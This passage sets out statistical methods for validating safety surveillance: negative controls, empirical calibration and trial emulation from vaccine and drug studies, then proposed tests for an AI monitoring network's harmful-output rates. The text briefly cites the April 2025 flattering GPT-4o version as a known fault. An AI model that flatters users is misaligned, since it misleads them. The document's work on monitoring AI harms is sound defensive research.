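Schuemie, Arshad and colleagues (2022), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Using Routinely Collected Healthcare Data*, tested methods that a network might use to monitor a new vaccine. They ran 25 versions of the main designs on six vaccines or groups of vaccines, in four American databases, with 93 negative controls. They repeated the analyses each month as the data accumulated, and produced 1,380,672 estimates in all.

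One negative control was a bruised toe after the 2009 swine flu vaccine. In one database, 14 people bruised a toe in the 28 days after about 156,000 vaccinations. The previous year's rate predicted 3.4, so a simple historical comparison gave a ratio of 4.08 (95% range 2.30 to 6.62), far above the threshold for an alarm. A self-controlled case series on the same database gave 1.07 (0.59 to 1.81).

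Historical comparisons and case-control studies tended to give ratios that were too high. Cohort studies, which compared vaccinated people with unvaccinated people, gave ratios that were too high or too low depending on when the researchers began follow-up for the unvaccinated group. When follow-up began at a doctor's visit, the unvaccinated group was probably sicker than average, and the vaccine looked too safe. When it began on a random day, the vaccine tended to look too dangerous. Propensity scores based on everything in the records didn't remove the problem.

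The team also needed positive controls, so it multiplied each negative-control estimate by 1.5, 2 or 4. This assumes that the systematic error is the same whether or not the vaccine has a real effect. The team planned to measure how many months each method took to detect 80% of these effects, but almost no method reached 80%, so it lowered the target to 50%. After a correction for systematic error (explained below), the self-controlled case series detected small effects fastest. Historical comparison did well when the vaccine quadrupled the risk. An AI company could reasonably use historical comparison as a quick alarm for large increases, but shouldn't trust it for small ones.

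### Comparison with randomised trials

Negative controls can show that a method raises false alarms, but not whether it gets the size of a real effect right. To check that, researchers can use ordinary health records to imitate a randomised trial, with similar patients, treatments and outcomes, and see whether they get the same result.

Wang and Schneeweiss describe the best-known attempt, RCT-DUPLICATE, in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*. The project used three sources of American insurance claims to copy 32 drug trials, two of which were still running when it began. The correlation between the trial results and the database results was 0.82. But the project chose trials that seemed feasible to copy with claims data, so agreement would probably be worse for the average drug question.

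*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 106 such pairs, including those from RCT-DUPLICATE. The correlation between the paired results was 0.58 overall and 0.83 among the 62 pairs where the database study copied the trial most closely. The average ratio between the two results was 0.97, so errors in opposite directions nearly cancelled out.

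Correlation is a generous measure. If every database study found exactly twice the trial's hazard ratio, the correlation between their logarithms would be perfect. The review therefore also tested whether each pair of results differed by more than chance would explain:

$$Z = \frac{\log R_{\text{database}} - \log R_{\text{trial}}}{\sqrt{\text{SE}_{\text{database}}^2 + \text{SE}_{\text{trial}}^2}}$$

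Here $R$ is the hazard ratio or similar measure, and SE is the standard error of its logarithm. In 84 of the 106 pairs (79%), $Z$ was between −1.96 and 1.96, which counts as agreement. This criterion is also lenient, since two very imprecise studies will nearly always meet it.

Some disagreements arise because the two studies answer slightly different questions. *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results* examined 29 of the RCT-DUPLICATE trials. Three features of the trials explained much of the disagreement: treatment began in hospital, where insurance claims don't show it; patients had to stop an existing medicine when they joined; and the drug took a long time to work.

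Agreement is much worse when nobody designs the database study to match the trial. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* combined 29 reviews that compared the two kinds of evidence. The median difference was small, a ratio of 0.92. But 43.2% of comparisons differed extremely, and in 17.6% the results differed significantly and pointed in opposite directions.

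### Empirical calibration

Researchers can also use negative controls to correct a result. This method, called empirical calibration, uses the errors on the negative controls to estimate the error on the question of interest.

Suppose analysts run the same study on 50 negative controls. The logarithm of each ratio should be 0, apart from random error. Instead, the logarithms average 0.1 and have a standard deviation of about 0.22. If each estimate has a standard error of 0.1, random error accounts for part of that spread, and the rest is systematic:

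$$\sigma = \sqrt{0.22^2 - 0.1^2} \approx 0.2$$

In practice, software estimates the average error $\mu$ and the spread $\sigma$ together, allowing for the different precision of each control. The calibrated test statistic is then

$$z = \frac{\log R - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + s^2}}$$

where $R$ is the ratio that the analysts found for the real question and $s$ is the standard error of its logarithm. The ordinary test statistic is just $\log R / s$, which assumes that $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are both zero.

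Suppose model A appears to produce 1.5 times as many harmful outputs as model B, with a standard error of 0.1. The logarithm of 1.5 is 0.405, so the ordinary statistic is 0.405/0.1, or about 4.1. The calibrated one is

$$z = \frac{0.405 - 0.1}{\sqrt{0.2^2 + 0.1^2}} = \frac{0.305}{0.224} \approx 1.4$$

| | Ordinary | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Test statistic | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Chance of a ratio this high if the models are equally safe | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 12 |
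| Estimated ratio | 1.50 | 1.36 |
| 95% range | 1.23 to 1.82 | 0.88 to 2.10 |

The evidence against model A, which looked overwhelming before calibration, is now weak. The calibrated range assumes that the error doesn't depend on the size of the true effect. Analysts can relax that assumption by adding positive controls.

Calibration worked well for the swine flu vaccine. Schuemie and colleagues checked each of the 93 negative controls every month for nine months, and calibrated each one using only the others. The table shows the share that raised a false alarm, which should be about 5%.

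| Correction | Historical comparison | Self-controlled case series |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 4.3% |
| For repeated testing (MaxSPRT) | 18.3% | 2.2% |
| Calibration | 10.8% | 5.4% |
| Both | 5.4% | 4.3% |

For the historical comparison, calibration removed more false alarms than correcting for repeated testing did. The self-controlled design needed neither adjustment. Its figures differ by only one to three outcomes out of 93, so the variation in that column means little.

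Calibration can also bring databases into closer agreement. Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving reproducibility by using high-throughput observational studies with empirical calibration*, compared 17 depression treatments for 22 outcomes and produced 17,718 estimates. The share of comparisons in which the four databases disagreed little beyond what chance would produce rose from 58% before calibration to 83% after. Some of that gain is automatic, because calibration widens the confidence intervals and wider intervals overlap more.

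### Where calibration goes wrong

The depression study also shows how calibration can fail. Its calibrated results agreed with four of five findings from randomised trials but reversed the fifth. Trials had found fewer sexual side effects with bupropion than with some other antidepressants. In one database, the rate of decreased libido was 1.43 times as high among people on bupropion as among those on sertraline, with a calibrated range of 1.09 to 1.89. Guidelines suggest bupropion for patients who have sexual side effects on other drugs, so many of its users may already have had the problem. The 52 negative controls, which included ingrown nails and gallstones, were unlikely to reveal that bias.

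In *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios*, Hwang, Quiroz and Gallego (2022) tested how much the choice of controls matters. They simulated studies of 50,000 people in which an unmeasured factor affected both the treatment and the outcome. They repeated each simulation 500 times, with five negative controls.

| Negative controls | Intervals containing the truth, before and after | Average width, before and after |
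|---|---|---|
| The hidden factor affects them exactly as it affects the outcome | 31%, 79% | 0.10, 0.44 |
| The hidden factor affects them to varying degrees | 31%, 91% | 0.10, 0.50 |
| The hidden factor doesn't affect them | 31%, 36% | 0.10, 0.13 |

Suitable controls helped a lot but made the intervals four to five times as wide. Unsuitable controls did almost nothing, and using 30 of them instead of five raised the success rate by only one percentage point. This failure is hard to detect because the estimates for the controls are close to zero, which makes the analysis look unbiased. Calibration can even make results worse. When the analysts' model left out an interaction between two factors, calibration reduced the share of intervals containing the truth from 96% to 87%, even though the controls had exactly the same problem.

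Calibration also makes real effects harder to detect. In the example of models A and B, extra records would reduce $s$ but not $\sigma$, so even with unlimited data, a ratio below about 1.64 would never be statistically significant in a two-sided test at the 5% level. To detect a smaller ratio, the analysts would need a study design with less systematic error. In simulations by Schuemie and colleagues, calibration barely reduced the chance of detecting real effects when there was no systematic error to correct.

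All of this depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the error on the real question comes from the same distribution as the errors on the controls. Schuemie and colleagues call this "a leap of faith", but argue that it's a smaller leap than assuming no systematic error. That seems right, but a calibrated interval isn't a guarantee, because calibrating each control with the others shows only that the controls resemble each other.

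The best protection is to choose controls carefully. Schuemie's *Method Validity* recommends 50 to 100 negative controls that share either the exposure or the outcome with the real question. They should be common enough to study and have some potential for bias. The last digit of someone's social security number would be a useless control because it's practically random, so even a badly confounded study would correctly find no effect.

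### Plant responses with known labels

An AI network could borrow these ideas. The tests below are all proposals, and they need to check the rates themselves as well as the ratios between them, which are mostly what the medical tests check. If a grader misses half of the harmful outputs from every model, the ratio between two models will be right, but both rates will be half what they should be.

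The simplest way to test a rate is to add a known number of harmful responses to the data. Outside experts could write 200 harmful responses, each in a realistic conversation, and add them to a copy of a partner's log for one week. The partner would then run the query on the log with and without them. If the grader flags 1,200 responses without the planted ones and 1,380 with them, it has found 180 of the 200, or 90%. The grader must label every other response the same way both times, or the difference will also include random changes in its labels.

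This tests the whole process, whereas a shared test set tests only the grader. If the count rises by just 90, the missing responses may have disappeared when the partner converted its records, or when a filter chose which ones to grade. The experts should also plant some difficult cases, such as a response logged just before midnight in the agreed time zone. They could put the same response in the logs of both a business and its model's host, to check that the network counts it only once.

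But written examples are probably easier to recognise than real ones, so 90% may be too high. The test is also weak at detecting low false positive rates. Even if the network wrongly flagged none of 1,000 planted harmless responses, its false positive rate could still be as high as 0.3% by the rule of three.

### Compare a model with itself

A developer could serve one model under two version names and assign users to the names at random. Any difference the network reports in the rate of harmful outputs would then be an error. If the network made 100 such comparisons, about five should be significant at the 5% level. If 15 are, the network is probably underestimating random error, perhaps because it treats many harmful responses to one user as independent events.

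Because the assignment is random, this test would not detect confounding, which is the same flaw the social security number has. To test for confounding, the network should compare the same model in places that people chose, such as two cloud services or two apps. After analysts adjust for differences between the users, the ratio should be 1. If the logarithms of these ratios average 0.1 with a systematic spread of 0.2, the network should correct its comparisons of rival models accordingly, as in the worked example.

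The system prompt, tools and safety filters would have to be identical, or the outputs could really differ. Few pairs of products will qualify. The network could get more negative controls from the first message each new user sends, because the model hasn't yet said anything to influence it. Analysts could check whether new users of two models are equally likely to mention things such as insomnia or an argument with a partner. If the rates still differ after adjustment, the two models attract different people in ways the analysts haven't accounted for. These controls may still miss whatever makes people seek out a permissive model for a harmful purpose.

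### Hide a known fault

The flattering version of GPT-4o from April 2025 would make a good positive control, if OpenAI still has the records. The dates are known, so investigators could check whether the network's methods would have raised an alarm, and how soon. But nobody knows the exact size of the increase in harm, and one example isn't enough to show that the methods give right answers.

Deliberately giving users a dangerous model would be unethical, so most positive controls would have to be artificial. A developer could give a model instructions that cause a particular fault, such as inventing tool results, and have it answer real prompts in a replay. Auditors would then swap some of its faulty responses into a copy of the log. If the log has 10 million responses and a normal fault rate of 5 per 100,000, it contains 500 faulty ones. Swapping in another 250, 500 or 1,500 would multiply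 the rate by 1.5, 2 or 4.

The auditors shouldn't add the faulty responses at random. Schuemie warns that randomly added cases have no confounding, which makes a method look better than it is. In the medical tests, researchers use a statistical model to add cases among the kinds of patients who already tend to have them. Auditors could similarly add faults to the kinds of conversations where they normally occur.

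This test would show how large an increase must be for the network to detect it, and how many weeks detection takes. It wouldn't show whether the network can detect a fault that nobody has defined, and the artificial faults may be more obvious than natural ones.

### Copy a randomised rollout

The network could check its answers against a developer's randomised rollouts, as RCT-DUPLICATE did with drug trials. Its analysts would estimate the difference between the old and new versions from users who chose their own version, without seeing the rollout's result. They would then compare their estimate with that result.

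Suppose the experiment finds that the new version produces 1.2 times as many harmful outputs, with a standard error of 0.08 on the log scale. The analysts find a ratio of 1.5, with a standard error of 0.1. Then

$$Z = \frac{0.405 - 0.182}{\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.08^2}} \approx 1.7$$

These results agree by the standard of the trial review, although one estimate is a 20% increase and the other a 50% increase. The network should therefore decide in advance how large a difference it can tolerate, and make sure the studies are precise enough to detect it.

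Judging a method properly would take a few dozen rollouts. Even then, success would show only that the method works for comparisons within a company. People who choose different versions of ChatGPT may differ from each other much less than ChatGPT users differ from people who choose a companion app. If both analyses use the same grader, they will also share its mistakes.

### Audit one site's full records

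Finally, an independent team working inside one partner could check that partner's answer by writing its own program, running it on the original logs and comparing the result with what the partner sent to the coordinating centre. The team could also divide the logs among ten pretend partners and check that the network's method gives the same result as analysing all the logs together.

No team can read 10 million responses, but it could run two very different graders and read everything that either one flags. Suppose the readers confirm 80 harmful responses from one grader and 75 from the other, and 60 of these are the same. The second grader found 60 of the first one's 80, which suggests that it finds about 75% of all harmful responses. The estimated total is therefore

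$$\frac{80 \times 75}{60} = 100$$

The two graders found 95 different harmful responses between them, and there are probably about five more that neither found, for a total of about 100. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. The estimate is reliable only if the graders' mistakes are unrelated. If both tend to miss the same subtle cases, as two language models well might, the true total is higher than 100.

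An audit like this would be the most convincing test of a partner's rate, but it would cover only one company and one period. If one partner in ten is misreporting, a single audit has a 10% chance of catching it. The auditors should therefore pick the partner and the week at random, after all the results are in, and go to a different partner each time.
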